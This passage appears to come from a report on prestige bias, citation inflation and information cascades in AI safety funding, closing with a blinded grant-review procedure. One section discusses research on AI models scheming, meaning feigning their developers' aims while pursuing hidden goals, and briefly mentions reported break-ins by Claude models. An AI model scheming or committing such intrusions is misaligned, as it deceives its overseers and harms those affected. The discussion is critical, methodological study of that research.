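*What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) studies a case where authors' names were omitted by accident. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose participants write technical standards for the internet, emailed its members about each new proposal. Between 2000 and 2003, busy clerks sometimes replaced authors' names in these emails with "et al.", though the proposals themselves still listed every author.

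Simcoe and Waguespack treated authors who had chaired an IETF working group as high-status. When a chair's name was visible, an unsolicited proposal had about a 15.5 per cent chance of publication, compared with 5.5 per cent for one with no chair among its authors. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 points of the ten-point gap. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, attributes up to three-quarters of the gap to names.

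Clerks used "et al." most in the rush before meetings, when proposals may have been less polished. To allow for this, Simcoe and Waguespack took the fall in publication rates when high-status names were hidden and subtracted the fall when low-status names were hidden. This works if the rush affected both groups of proposals equally. The result also depends heavily on 127 proposals where the email left out a chair's name.

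Readers seem to have used names as a guide to competence. Once Simcoe and Waguespack accounted for authors' earlier publications, hiding a chair's name had almost no effect, but hiding a productive author's name still had one. Names also made no difference to the working groups' own proposals, which got more attention and had about a 47 per cent chance of publication.

These are effects on publication. Simcoe and Waguespack separately compared citations to the published documents and found that chairs' documents received more citations from other IETF documents, but not clearly more from patents or academic journals. Insiders may have cited chairs out of deference, or chairs may have written about problems that mattered mainly to insiders.

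### The effect of being noticed

Some of a famous lab's citations may come from people who would have cited an unknown author's paper just as readily if they had heard of it. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much being noticed helps, using about 551,000 invitations to review papers for a medical journal. Each invitation showed the paper's title, abstract and authors' names.

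Wang and colleagues left out people who agreed to review a paper, because they are often already interested in its author's work. They compared about 247,000 cases in which someone clicked to decline the invitation, and so had probably seen the abstract, with 204,000 in which the person never responded. Before the invitation, the two groups cited the corresponding author equally often. Afterwards, those who had clicked to decline cited that author 12 to 14 per cent more than those who never responded.

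In absolute terms, this is about 0.002 extra citations per person per year, or one extra citation a year for roughly every 500 people who see an abstract. If a lab's announcement reached 10,000 researchers as relevant as these reviewers, the same rate would give the author about 20 extra citations a year. The real number would be lower because much of a lab's audience never writes papers.

People who click may also be more active researchers. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used the roughly 10 per cent of invitations sent at weekends, when people are less likely to respond. If those invitations were otherwise like the weekday ones, any difference in later citations should come from exposure.

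This method estimates a much larger effect, 0.021 to 0.029 citations a year, which would mean that seeing one abstract more than doubles the rate at which someone cites its author. Wang and colleagues conclude that the simpler comparison understates the effect. But the smaller weekend estimate, 0.021, has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.002 to 0.040, so the true effect could be close to the simpler comparison's estimate.

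The day of the week could also have influenced who agreed to review. If so, leaving those people out would make the weekend and weekday groups differ in their interest in the work. A doubling from a single email seems too large to trust, so the 12 to 14 per cent figure is probably more reliable.

### How the effects compare

The table gives each effect as a ratio. For the internet standards, it compares the 15.5 per cent chance of publication when the name is visible with the 8.9 per cent chance there would be if it were not.

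| What changed | Source and comparison | Outcome | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's standing | Azoulay and colleagues: papers from the year before appointment | Citations over ten years | 1.35 |
| Author's standing | Azoulay and colleagues: older papers | Citations over ten years | About 1 |
| Author's visible name | Simcoe and Waguespack: unsolicited proposals | Chance of publication | 1.7 |
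| Author's visible name | Simcoe and Waguespack: working groups' proposals | Chance of publication | About 1 |
| Venue | Larivière and Gingras: higher- or lower-impact journal | Citations | 1.65 to 1.9 |
| Venue | Traag: *Nature* or arXiv only | Citations | More than 20 |
| Attention | Wang and colleagues: simple comparison | Citations to the author per year | 1.12 to 1.14 |
| Attention | Wang and colleagues: weekend invitations | Citations to the author per year | 2.4 to 2.9 |

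Multiplying the rows together would double-count part of the prestige effect. A well-known author gets more attention and may get into better journals, so the author effect already includes some of the other two.

The company papers in the data from Strauss and colleagues had about 3.5 times as many citations as the university papers. If a company's name raised a paper's citations as much as an HHMI appointment does for a recent paper, it would account for a factor of 1.35, or about a quarter of the gap on a log scale. Other differences between the papers would have to explain the remaining factor of 2.6. If the name raised citations as much as the better journal did in the duplicate pairs, it would account for about half the gap.

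These are only illustrations, since neither estimate comes from AI research and a few very highly cited papers dominate the company averages. A frontier lab's name could also raise an unknown researcher's citations more than an HHMI appointment raises an established one's. But the name's effect would have to be unusually large to explain the whole gap.

### Removing prestige from a citation count

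Using a simple regression to correct citation counts for any inflation from prestige also removes some real quality. The correction estimates how citations rise with prestige and subtracts the predicted amount from each paper's count. But the regression attributes the whole of c + b × d to prestige, and the b × d part is due to real quality.

With the same numbers as before, the regression puts the effect of prestige at 0.8, while the true effect is 0.3. The next table applies both corrections to an average lab paper and two papers by unknown authors.

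| Paper | True quality | Prestige | Log citations | After subtracting 0.8 per step | After subtracting 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lab paper | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unknown author, good paper | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unknown author, very good paper | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ranking by raw citations puts the lab paper first, although the very good paper by an unknown author is better. The full correction fixes that mistake but wrongly puts the lab paper last. Subtracting 0.3 is the only method that gets the order right. The full correction would be safe if lab papers were no better on average than other papers, but the correction is meant to help us find out whether that is true.

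A correction for prestige that included a lab's computing power would also penalise the lab's papers for any reliability that the extra power added.

In *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications*, Balzer and Benlahlou (2024) predict the citations of biomedical papers using only features that a reviewer could see in double-blind review, such as a paper's length, language, type and number of references. They propose evaluating research by its predicted citations instead of its actual ones. Their fullest model explains about 43 per cent of the variation in citations weighted by the standing of the citing journal.

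The prediction contains almost no information about whether the paper is right. Two papers with the same features get the same score even if one has a fatal error, and the method discards the part of the citation count that might have distinguished them. Balzer and Benlahlou acknowledge that leaving out authors and journals also removes influences other than prestige.

They describe the features as immune to manipulation, but an author can easily add references. In the full model, doubling an already long reference list raises the predicted weighted citations by about 64 per cent. Funders who used these scores would be acting much like the hypothetical committees mentioned earlier, which choose papers by the length of their reference lists. A paper in another language scores about a quarter as much as an otherwise identical English one, which is hard to defend as a measure of scientific merit.

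Prestige can still influence a model's results when it is left out of the model. If famous authors tend to cite more papers, the estimated effect of long reference lists will include some of the citations that fame attracted. This is the same omitted-variable problem as before, with prestige as the omitted variable.

Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its journal can also remove information about the paper's quality. In Traag's example, reviewers at a good journal may check a paper's methods carefully, while later readers mostly rely on the journal's name when choosing what to cite. Citations then reflect the soundness of the methods only through the journal's influence, which dividing by the journal's average removes. Traag cites a study in which citations adjusted this way had no correlation with evaluations of the research, although he notes that the journal's name may have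 influenced the evaluators too.

Dividing an alignment paper's citations by its lab's average would have a similar flaw. It would help identify the lab's best papers but couldn't show whether they were better than anyone else's.

A sound correction would subtract only c, estimated from a comparison where the paper stays the same. But c seems to vary between papers. In the HHMI study it was about 0.3 for recent papers and close to zero for older ones, so a fixed discount for every famous author would be too small for some papers and too large for others.

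### How to estimate a lab's effect in AI safety

*Made in Academia* (Bikard, 2018) comes fairly close to measuring a lab effect. It compares how inventors used the same discoveries when teams in industry and academia had both made them. In London Business School's *Academia and industry advancing science and technology together*, Bikard says that inventors "pay significantly less attention" to discoveries from academia. The citation gap in AI runs in the same direction. But inventors may reasonably expect a company's version to be closer to a working product, and alignment researchers have different needs.

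A study of AI safety could track citations to papers that researchers published before joining a frontier lab. Suppose someone posts an interpretability paper in January and joins Anthropic in October. The move can't change the January version, so the study would compare how fast its citations rise after October with how fast they rise for a similar paper whose author didn't move.

For example, if the mover's paper goes from four citations a month to seven, while the matched paper goes from four to six, the estimated effect of the move would be one citation a month. The best comparison papers would probably come from researchers who joined a lab a year or two later, because labs wanted to hire both groups. The comparison would have to stop before the later group's moves became known.

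The main threat to the comparison is that a lab may hire someone because their latest paper is quickly gaining citations. Matching on earlier citations helps, but a recent paper has few of them. Limiting the study to papers at least two years old would make the comparison more trustworthy, but the HHMI results suggest that those papers may gain little from their author's new standing.

New colleagues could also raise the count by citing the mover's work, so the study should leave out citations from the mover's new employer, as well as self-citations. It could also borrow the IETF comparison and count citations from safety researchers separately from those in the rest of machine learning. A rise only among safety researchers might mean that they were deferring to the lab, or that they were better placed to see why the work mattered.

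The lab might also promote the old paper, or give its author the computing power for a follow-up that sends readers back to it. Those citations would result from joining the lab, but not from its name. Nearby colleagues matter too. Coughter, summarising research by Chandra and Xu for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, reports that star scientists account for about two-thirds of an institution's effect on research. A comparison with people who joined well-funded but less famous organisations would help separate the effect of the lab's name from the benefits of a better job.

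Because the old paper still lists the author's old affiliation, even a clean result would estimate only how a job at Anthropic affects a researcher's standing, not the effect of putting Anthropic's name on a new paper. Citation databases would also miss much of the discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people often link to a paper instead of formally citing it.

A similar study of AI safety researchers might include too few people to give a precise estimate. The HHMI analysis of papers from the year before appointment used 549 pairs of papers involving 247 appointed scientists, but its estimate of 1.9 extra citations a year had a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.5. AI safety is a much smaller field, and many of its researchers had published little before a lab hired them.

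## How early approval grows into reputation

A researcher who wins one grant can mention it when applying for the next. If every funder treats earlier grants as evidence, a lucky first grant can grow into a reputation even though each funder reasons sensibly. This is a reputation cascade, in which later judges copy earlier ones and stop using their own information.

### Why sensible judges copy each other

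Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modeled how this can happen in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, judges decide in turn whether to approve something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each judge forms a private impression, which is right with probability p, and sees the earlier judges' decisions but not their reasons. Judges gain nothing by conforming, and a judge whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

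Suppose a research proposal is good and p is 0.7. The first judge follows her own impression. If she approves, a second judge with a favourable impression approves too. A second judge with an unfavourable impression has one sign in favour and one against, so he tosses a coin. The chance that both approve is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595,

and the chance that both reject is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.

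They disagree the remaining 21 per cent of the time.

If both approved, a third judge with an unfavourable impression should still think the proposal 57 per cent likely to be good, and so approves it. But the third judge would have approved it anyway, so this approval tells the fourth judge nothing new. The fourth judge is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the first two disagreed, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the third judge. The chance that the judges eventually settle on rejecting the good proposal is

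0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25.

The judges settle on approving a bad proposal equally often. A single judge would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a long line of judges does only slightly better than one. A majority vote of eleven judges who can't see each other's verdicts would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time. The cascade wastes most of the judges' impressions because it starts so early, with a 79 per cent chance of having begun after two judges and a 96 per cent chance after four.

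The 25 per cent error rate depends partly on having undecided judges toss a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, instead has them follow their own impressions. Their verdicts then give later judges more information, and the error rate falls to 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16 per cent. The table also includes accuracies of 0.62 and 0.80, the rough estimates from the TASTE experiment for safety researchers before discussion and when they were strongly confident after it.

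| Accuracy of each judge | One judge wrong | Cascade wrong, coin tosses | Cascade wrong, own impression breaks ties | Majority of eleven wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 38% | 34% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 14% | 6% | 1% |

An outsider who sees ten approvals and no rejections can easily overestimate how strong that evidence is. The odds that the proposal is good are about 4,800 to 1 if ten judges with an accuracy of 0.7 decided independently, but only about 3 to 1 if they decided in sequence and tossed coins when undecided.

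A slightly better first judge can make the group worse. Suppose judges decide in turn, and everyone knows that the first is right 71 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent. The second judge does best to copy the first, as do all the later judges, so the whole group is wrong 29 per cent of the time. If the first judge is right only 69 per cent of the time, the second follows his own impression instead. Later judges then have more information, and the group ends up wrong about 20 per cent of the time. A well-informed funder that always moves first could therefore leave the other funders with less information.

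The model assumes that judges see only whether earlier judges said yes or no. If they could see each other's impressions, later judges would almost always be right. Finely graded verdicts also help, because a score of 6.2 shows doubt that would be lost in a verdict of "approved".

### Experiments that hand out early success

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how visible popularity affects success. The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

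They used each song's popularity among people who couldn't see the counts as a measure of its quality. Higher-quality songs did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than chance differences between independent listeners would explain.

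Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Some of this increase may have come from people trying whatever was at the top, without assuming it was better. The same could happen on a forum that puts highly rated posts first. The comparison is limited because liking a song is a matter of taste, and a safety paper can be wrong however many people like it.

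Salganik and Watts then showed new participants an inverted ranking of the songs' popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports that many songs became popular because people believed they already were, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes experiments in which Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave randomly chosen people early success on four real websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers chose 200 new projects without any funding and donated to a random half. Of the projects they supported, 70 per cent later attracted money from someone else, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. On a review site, they rated a random selection of good new reviews as "very helpful".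 Two weeks later, these reviews had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, against 11.4 for the others. Awards to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors also led to more awards from other people.

Early success beyond the first gift didn't help much. In another Kickstarter trial, 32 per cent of projects without a gift later attracted a donor, compared with 74 per cent after one gift and 87 per cent after four, but the difference between one gift and four wasn't statistically significant. A dozen early signatures had a weaker effect on petitions, and a larger repeat, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, found a significant but small effect. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that success breeding success may not produce extreme inequality on its own. A first grant may similarly help an unknown researcher much more than a fifth would.

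### Just above and just below the funding line

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, tested whether research grants work the same way. The Dutch science funder NWO ranks recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000, and funds everyone above a line. The line creates a natural experiment because applicants just above and just below it had nearly identical scores, so which of them won was close to chance.

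| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had on average received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Yet winning didn't measurably increase their publications or citations. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers gave credit for the first grant itself, although the money could also have given winners time to write better proposals.

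Part of the gap arose because narrow losers chose to apply for mid-career grants less often than narrow winners. Among those who applied, about 44 per cent of the winners got one (26 out of 59), compared with 25 per cent of the losers (10 out of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of all narrow losers would have won a grant, instead of 10 per cent. Fewer applications would therefore account for about 5 points of the 16-point gap, and a lower success rate for the other 11. This split is approximate because losers who try again may be unusually determined or able.

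A later replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a much smaller effect across programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding line, 20 per cent of those who won an early grant won a later one from the same funder, compared with 18 per cent of those who lost. Earlier winners applied more often, but there was no consistent sign that reviewers gave them better scores. The study didn't follow people who applied to a different funder, so it may count some of them as having given up. Most of these funders also had no sharp cut-off, which makes the comparison less clean than the Dutch one.

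If the replication is right, early approval leads to more approval mainly because rejected applicants stop applying. A cascade model, in which reviewers copy earlier reviewers, leaves this out. The effect could matter a good deal in AI safety, where a promising applicant who is denied a grant may take an ordinary software job and never apply again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which costs a funder almost nothing.

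### How refutation can end a cascade

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose judges have been approving a line of research in a cascade when someone publishes a negative test of its central idea. With p = 0.7 and coin tosses, the test only has to be right slightly more than 57 per cent of the time for the next judge to go back to using her own impression. This is true however many people have joined the cascade, since only the first two approvals carried any information.

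A few such tests can greatly improve a group's chances of reaching the right judgment. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated a line of 1,000 judges, each with an accuracy of 0.75. Without any public evidence, the judges reached the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public signal raised this to 86 per cent, and ten raised it to 98 per cent. Each signal was no more accurate than a single judge.

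Refutation works only if people hear about it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a case where they mostly didn't. The claim was that muscles affected by the disease inclusion body myositis produce a protein, beta amyloid, that damages them. Greenberg mapped 675 citations concerning this claim among 242 papers. Four experimental papers supporting it, all from the same laboratory, received 94 per cent of the citations to the original data, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it shared the other 6 per cent.

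Many other papers repeated the claim without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. A reader who checked only a recent paper's references would have seen what looked like broad agreement.

Judges in the cascade model use all the public evidence they have, but authors citing beta amyloid papers left some out, perhaps because they hadn't read it or because it didn't help their argument. Readers could miss a negative result on an alignment method in the same way if an unknown researcher posts it on a forum and the lab papers on the method never mention it.

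### Funders, friends and forum votes

Several conditions in AI safety favour cascades. One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money, and smaller funders can often find out whom it has supported. A grant is a yes-or-no decision, and the reasons for it may never become public. Places on training programmes are credentials too. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. With so many applicants turned away, luck probably decides some of the close cases, but everyone admitted can put MATS on a CV.

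Opinions also spread quickly among friends. Much of the field is based in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to Transformer, researchers often work near, live with or date each other. An adviser may hear what three respected colleagues think of an applicant before reading the application. If all three got their opinion from the same person, the adviser should count it as one opinion.

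But unlike the judges in the model, friends can explain their reasons. If a colleague says that an applicant's main experiment lacked a control, the adviser can check. So close ties could make funding decisions better or worse, depending on whether people share their evidence or only their conclusions.

It isn't known whether smaller funders follow the largest one. Some may look for projects it has overlooked. The largest funder's mistakes may matter more than any copying.

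Votes on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are closer to the song experiment, because readers see a post's score before they vote. On LessWrong, a vote from a well-regarded user also counts for more. The comments often contain detailed objections, which give careful readers a better guide than the score. Machine learning as a whole has a similar problem with social media. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at conferences if their clout mostly depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

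After LessWrong's users voted on the forum's best posts of 2018, one of the organisers considered holding a similar review of alignment research, but worried that it would "sort by prestige" and that this would do more harm in alignment because the stakes were higher. One proposed solution was to run a survey without a ranking and award prizes a decade or more later, when people could better tell which work had mattered.

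One voter doubted that prestige would be a serious problem in an alignment review. They admitted marking down a post in the earlier vote partly because of what they knew about its author, but thought this would rarely happen with technical work. A researcher from a different part of the field agreed that prestige could distort the results but worried more that the ratings would mislead newcomers. This researcher thought the field had two camps that didn't understand why the other's work was useful, so their ratings of each other's work would be a poor measure of its value. Newcomers would believe the ratings anyway, because a formal review looks more authoritative than a comment.

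Someone replied that people should judge ideas on their merits and answer bad ones with counterarguments. The researcher answered that a newcomer who sees fifty experts arguing for a claim and one against should usually believe the fifty, even if the one seems more convincing. That is good advice if the fifty reached their views separately, but if forty-eight of them copied the first two, the newcomer is relying on the judgment of only two people.

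Another commenter described how this could become permanent. High-status researchers decide what counts as good research, and newcomers gain status by doing that kind of research and holding the same beliefs. The commenter accepted that people work partly for recognition, and objected only to status that no longer matches real progress. The discussion produced no data on how often this happens, so it is evidence only that people in the field take the risk seriously.

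### Did interpretability spread by imitation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, such as the components that make it recognise a name or refuse a request. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided". In a remark that Transformer quotes, he attributed the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, a few early, prominent judges made the topic popular, and its popularity is poor evidence of its value.

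There is a reasonable case that interpretability research grew on merit. A model that misleads people can't be trusted to describe itself, so safety researchers have good reason to look inside it. Students can do useful experiments on small open models without a lab's budget. They can also test an explanation by switching off the part of the model that supposedly causes a behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour stops, so their results are easier to check than most claims about future systems.

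Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. This suggests that people outside Anthropic's circle had already found these questions worth studying, which is some evidence of independent judgment. But it also suggests that the newcomers didn't choose the topic by weighing the evidence, since they would then probably have read more of the earlier work.

People can also crowd into a topic regardless of what anyone thinks of it. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joke about why academics take up the field: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Someone who joins for the jobs and collaborators isn't necessarily copying a judgment about quality. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat such practical benefits as a separate and more persistent cause of conformity,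 because each new arrival makes the topic more attractive to the next.

In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced what the publication Transformer describes as a partial withdrawal from mechanistic interpretability. Earlier that year its researchers had reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into simpler features, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. This team, at least, acted on its own evidence instead of following the field. The withdrawal counts against the most ambitious hopes for these methods, but it doesn't show that the earlier enthusiasm was imitation, since people who judge independently can also be wrong.

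DeepMind's cutback in interpretability could itself start a cascade. A funder who drops interpretability because of it, without reading the experiments, is no better informed than one who took it up because Anthropic liked it.

The order in which researchers took up the topic could provide better evidence. If those who had little contact with Anthropic or its funders took it up at about the same rate as those who had a lot, imitation probably isn't the main explanation. It would help to know what each of them had read and been offered at the time, because a new result or funding source could have reached both groups at once.

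Funders could also compare the interpretability projects they barely approved with similarly borderline projects they funded on other topics. If they lowered their standards for interpretability because others favoured it, the borderline interpretability projects should turn out worse. Funders could judge this by whether other teams can reproduce the results or use them to find a fault in a model, which would be a better measure than citations.

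How quickly people leave a topic is harder to interpret. The cascade model predicts that modest bad news can make people leave quickly, while those with strong evidence of their own should change their minds less. But someone whose job and skills depend on the topic might stay after losing faith in it.

### Scheming and the chimpanzees

Researchers who study AI scheming ask whether a model might pretend to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed too much human thinking to the animals and lacked a clear theory, and that scheming research risks the same mistakes.

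Summerfield and colleagues also say, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon. They argue that such authors may over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. The critics don't dismiss the danger, and they think taking it seriously requires more careful evidence.

Ten papers by the same people aren't ten independent judgments. But in any new specialty, even one that turns out to be right, the early papers come from a small set of overlapping authors. Researchers who worry about powerful AI are also most likely to study scheming, so their shared worry may have come before the research rather than spreading through it. They could therefore make the same mistake without copying anyone, and asking them to judge separately wouldn't fix it.

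Researchers could test for over-interpretation by giving the same transcripts of model behaviour to people with different views about AI risk, without saying where the transcripts came from. Some would come from published scheming experiments and others from controls in which researchers had asked the model to play a deceptive character. If worried readers saw scheming in both kinds and sceptical readers saw it in neither, their answers would mostly reflect what they already believed. If both groups could tell the two kinds apart, that would be evidence of shared good judgment.

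Since the critique appeared, Anthropic has reported the break-ins by Claude models, so the evidence of harmful behaviour no longer comes only from experiments designed to find it. The break-ins were serious, but they aren't clear evidence of a hidden long-term aim.

Enthusiasm for ape language research faded after one of the field's own researchers publicly refuted it. Herbert Terrace had led a project that taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, and at first he thought Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he saw that Nim was often imitating signs his teachers had just made. Terrace published this in 1979, and much of the field's funding soon disappeared. Other researchers objected that Nim had been poorly trained and that their own apes had done better. People who gave up on every ape project because of Terrace's paper may have been copying his judgment rather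 than assessing each project themselves.

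## How funders and readers can judge the work before the name

A funder can limit both status bias and copied opinions by having reviewers score a proposal before they see the applicant's name or anyone else's opinion. It can reveal the name later, when reviewers can compare the applicant's reputation with a score they have already written down.

### What safety funders do now

In 2025, the head of an American AI policy group complained that the largest institutional funders of AI safety had no written rubrics for scoring applications. Several of those funders had turned the group down and it had run out of money, so its head was not a neutral observer. The complaint also concerned policy and advocacy grants, not technical research. But it drew on the funders' published criteria and letters, which give some idea of how they decide.

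Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, "holistically" weighed six considerations for AI governance grants, including the applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to achieve its aim), track record, judgment and cost-effectiveness. The Long-Term Future Fund gave each application to a lead assessor, who scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved applications whose average was above a threshold, at one point 2.9. Longview Philanthropy wrote quantitative predictions for the grants it recommended to donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund passed on comments from the people who recommend its grants, one of whom admitted to mainly deferring to people in Washington.

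A single score doesn't show how much the applicant's record contributed to it. Two fund managers could each give a +3, one because of the plan and the other because of the applicant's last employer, and nobody could tell from the scores which manager had which reason. The recommender who deferred to people in Washington acted like the judges in a cascade.

The funders saw the complaint before it was published and corrected some details. Individual grantmakers also defended their methods. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately used people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would chase the targets, for example by holding pointless meetings if the funder counted meetings. A third thought cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that funders mostly had to rely on their best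 guesses.

These are good reasons not to award grants by formula. The complaint's model was a scheme for homelessness services, which gave points for results such as the share of clients enrolled in health insurance. Alignment research has few results that can be counted like that. But funders can use a rubric to ask every reviewer the same questions without counting anything, and reviewers with different principles can still give different answers. Under the complaint's proposal, grantmakers could also have overruled the scores if they wrote down why.

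### A procedure for scoring the content first

The funder should write the rubric before anyone reads a proposal, because otherwise reviewers can choose criteria that favour an applicant they like. Reviewers would score each part of research quality from 1 to 5: whether the method would answer the question, whether a competent reader would learn something whatever the result, and whether anyone would act on the result in a way that makes harm less likely. The rubric should describe what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5 solely in terms of content, unlike the TASTE instructions, which defined a 5 by the level of a mentor in Anthropic's programme.

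Some evidence supports keeping the scores separate. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, Krummel (2026) describes a trial in which reviewers scored a manuscript's quality (its rigour) separately from its impact (its perceived significance). Across 162 reviews, they agreed more about quality than about impact. The trial wasn't about AI safety, and reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Still, a single overall score would probably mix a fairly stable judgment with a much noisier one.

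Reviewers should then score the proposals without names. It is faster to have applicants write an anonymous proposal and put everything about themselves on a separate page than to strip names from finished applications. Some reviewers will still recognise the author, so they should write down any guess about who it is. A coordinator who knows the names should assign the reviewers, to avoid obvious conflicts of interest.

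Reviewers should also submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, has a similar option for choosing which papers to evaluate. Visitors to its website *Research candidates for evaluation* can hide each paper's existing scores and analyses until they have rated it themselves. They rate how much a paper needs an evaluation, not how good it is, but the same design would work for grants and costs almost nothing to run.

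Discussion lets a reviewer who noticed a missing control tell the others. Reviewers don't have to reach agreement. Discussion alone didn't increase agreement between pairs in Baig and colleagues' experiment, so reviewers need only discuss proposals on which they differ widely. They then revise their scores separately. Senior or confident people may still win arguments when they're wrong, so the coordinator should keep the original scores.

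The coordinator now reveals the names, but only for proposals still under consideration. Reviewers consider whether the applicants can carry out their plan and whether anyone involved has a conflict of interest. They don't rescore the idea, because that would risk counting the name twice. Prestige can still influence this step if a reviewer is excited by a lab employee's plan that they would call overambitious from a stranger. Reviewers who judge a plan "not feasible" should therefore have to give a specific reason that the applicant could answer, such as that nobody on the team has trained a model of this size.

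The coordinator records every score change, the reason for it, and whether the reviewer knew the name at the time. If most changes made after reviewers learn the names help people from famous labs, the funder has found a problem it would otherwise have missed. Reviewers may hesitate to make a justified change if they expect to have to defend it, so it is probably best to publish only the totals.

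Finally, the funder draws lots among proposals too close to rank.

Leaving the applicant's record until the end ignores some evidence, but the feasibility check keeps what matters most for a proposal, the evidence about whether the applicant can do the work. A funder that thinks the record deserves more weight can fix a bonus in advance, say 0.2 points for applicants whose earlier results other teams have reproduced, so that everyone knows the size of the adjustment and can remove it.

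### Forty proposals and ten grants

Suppose a funder has ten grants of $100,000 to give and receives 40 two-page proposals. Ten reviewers read 12 proposals each, so every proposal gets three readings. On the five-point scale, the true quality of the proposals has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a single reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 0.8. Two reviewers' scores would then correlate at about 0.28, between the figures for ICLR in 2025 before and after discussion. The average of three scores should get a weight of about 0.54.

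Even a small bias would matter. Suppose half the applicants work at famous labs and their proposals are no better than the others. If reviewers who could see names added 0.3 points to each proposal from a famous lab, those applicants would win about 6.4 of the ten grants on average, instead of five.

The reviewers' first scores differ by two points or more on eight proposals. One is a plan to detect a model's lies from its internal activity. Two reviewers give the method a 4, but the third gives it a 2, because the lies in the test data are all longer than the true statements and the detector might just be measuring length. The other two hadn't noticed this and lower their scores. On another proposal, the reviewers disagree about whether future models will still reason in readable text. Nobody changes their mind, and they move on after 15 minutes.

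The funding cutoff is about 3.5, and the funder decided in advance to treat any proposal within 0.15 of it as tied. After discussion, seven proposals average above 3.65, six are between 3.35 and 3.65, and 27 are lower.

The coordinator reveals the names behind the top 13 proposals. One of the leading seven needs access to an unreleased model, and the model's developer has refused, so that proposal drops out. A reviewer of another turns out to be the applicant's former flatmate. A spare reviewer who hasn't seen the name provides a replacement score, which brings the average to 3.6 and moves the proposal into the tied group. The funder pays for the remaining five outright and draws lots among the seven tied proposals for the other five grants, giving each a 71 per cent chance.

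| Step | Proposals involved | Main problem it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that proposals are anonymous | 40 | Status bias | 7 hours |
| Score alone | 40 | Copying | 60 hours |
| Discuss wide disagreements | 8 | Missed facts | 6 hours |
| Reveal names | 13 | Plans the team can't carry out, conflicts of interest | 9 hours |
| Draw lots | 7 | Favouritism near the line | Minutes |

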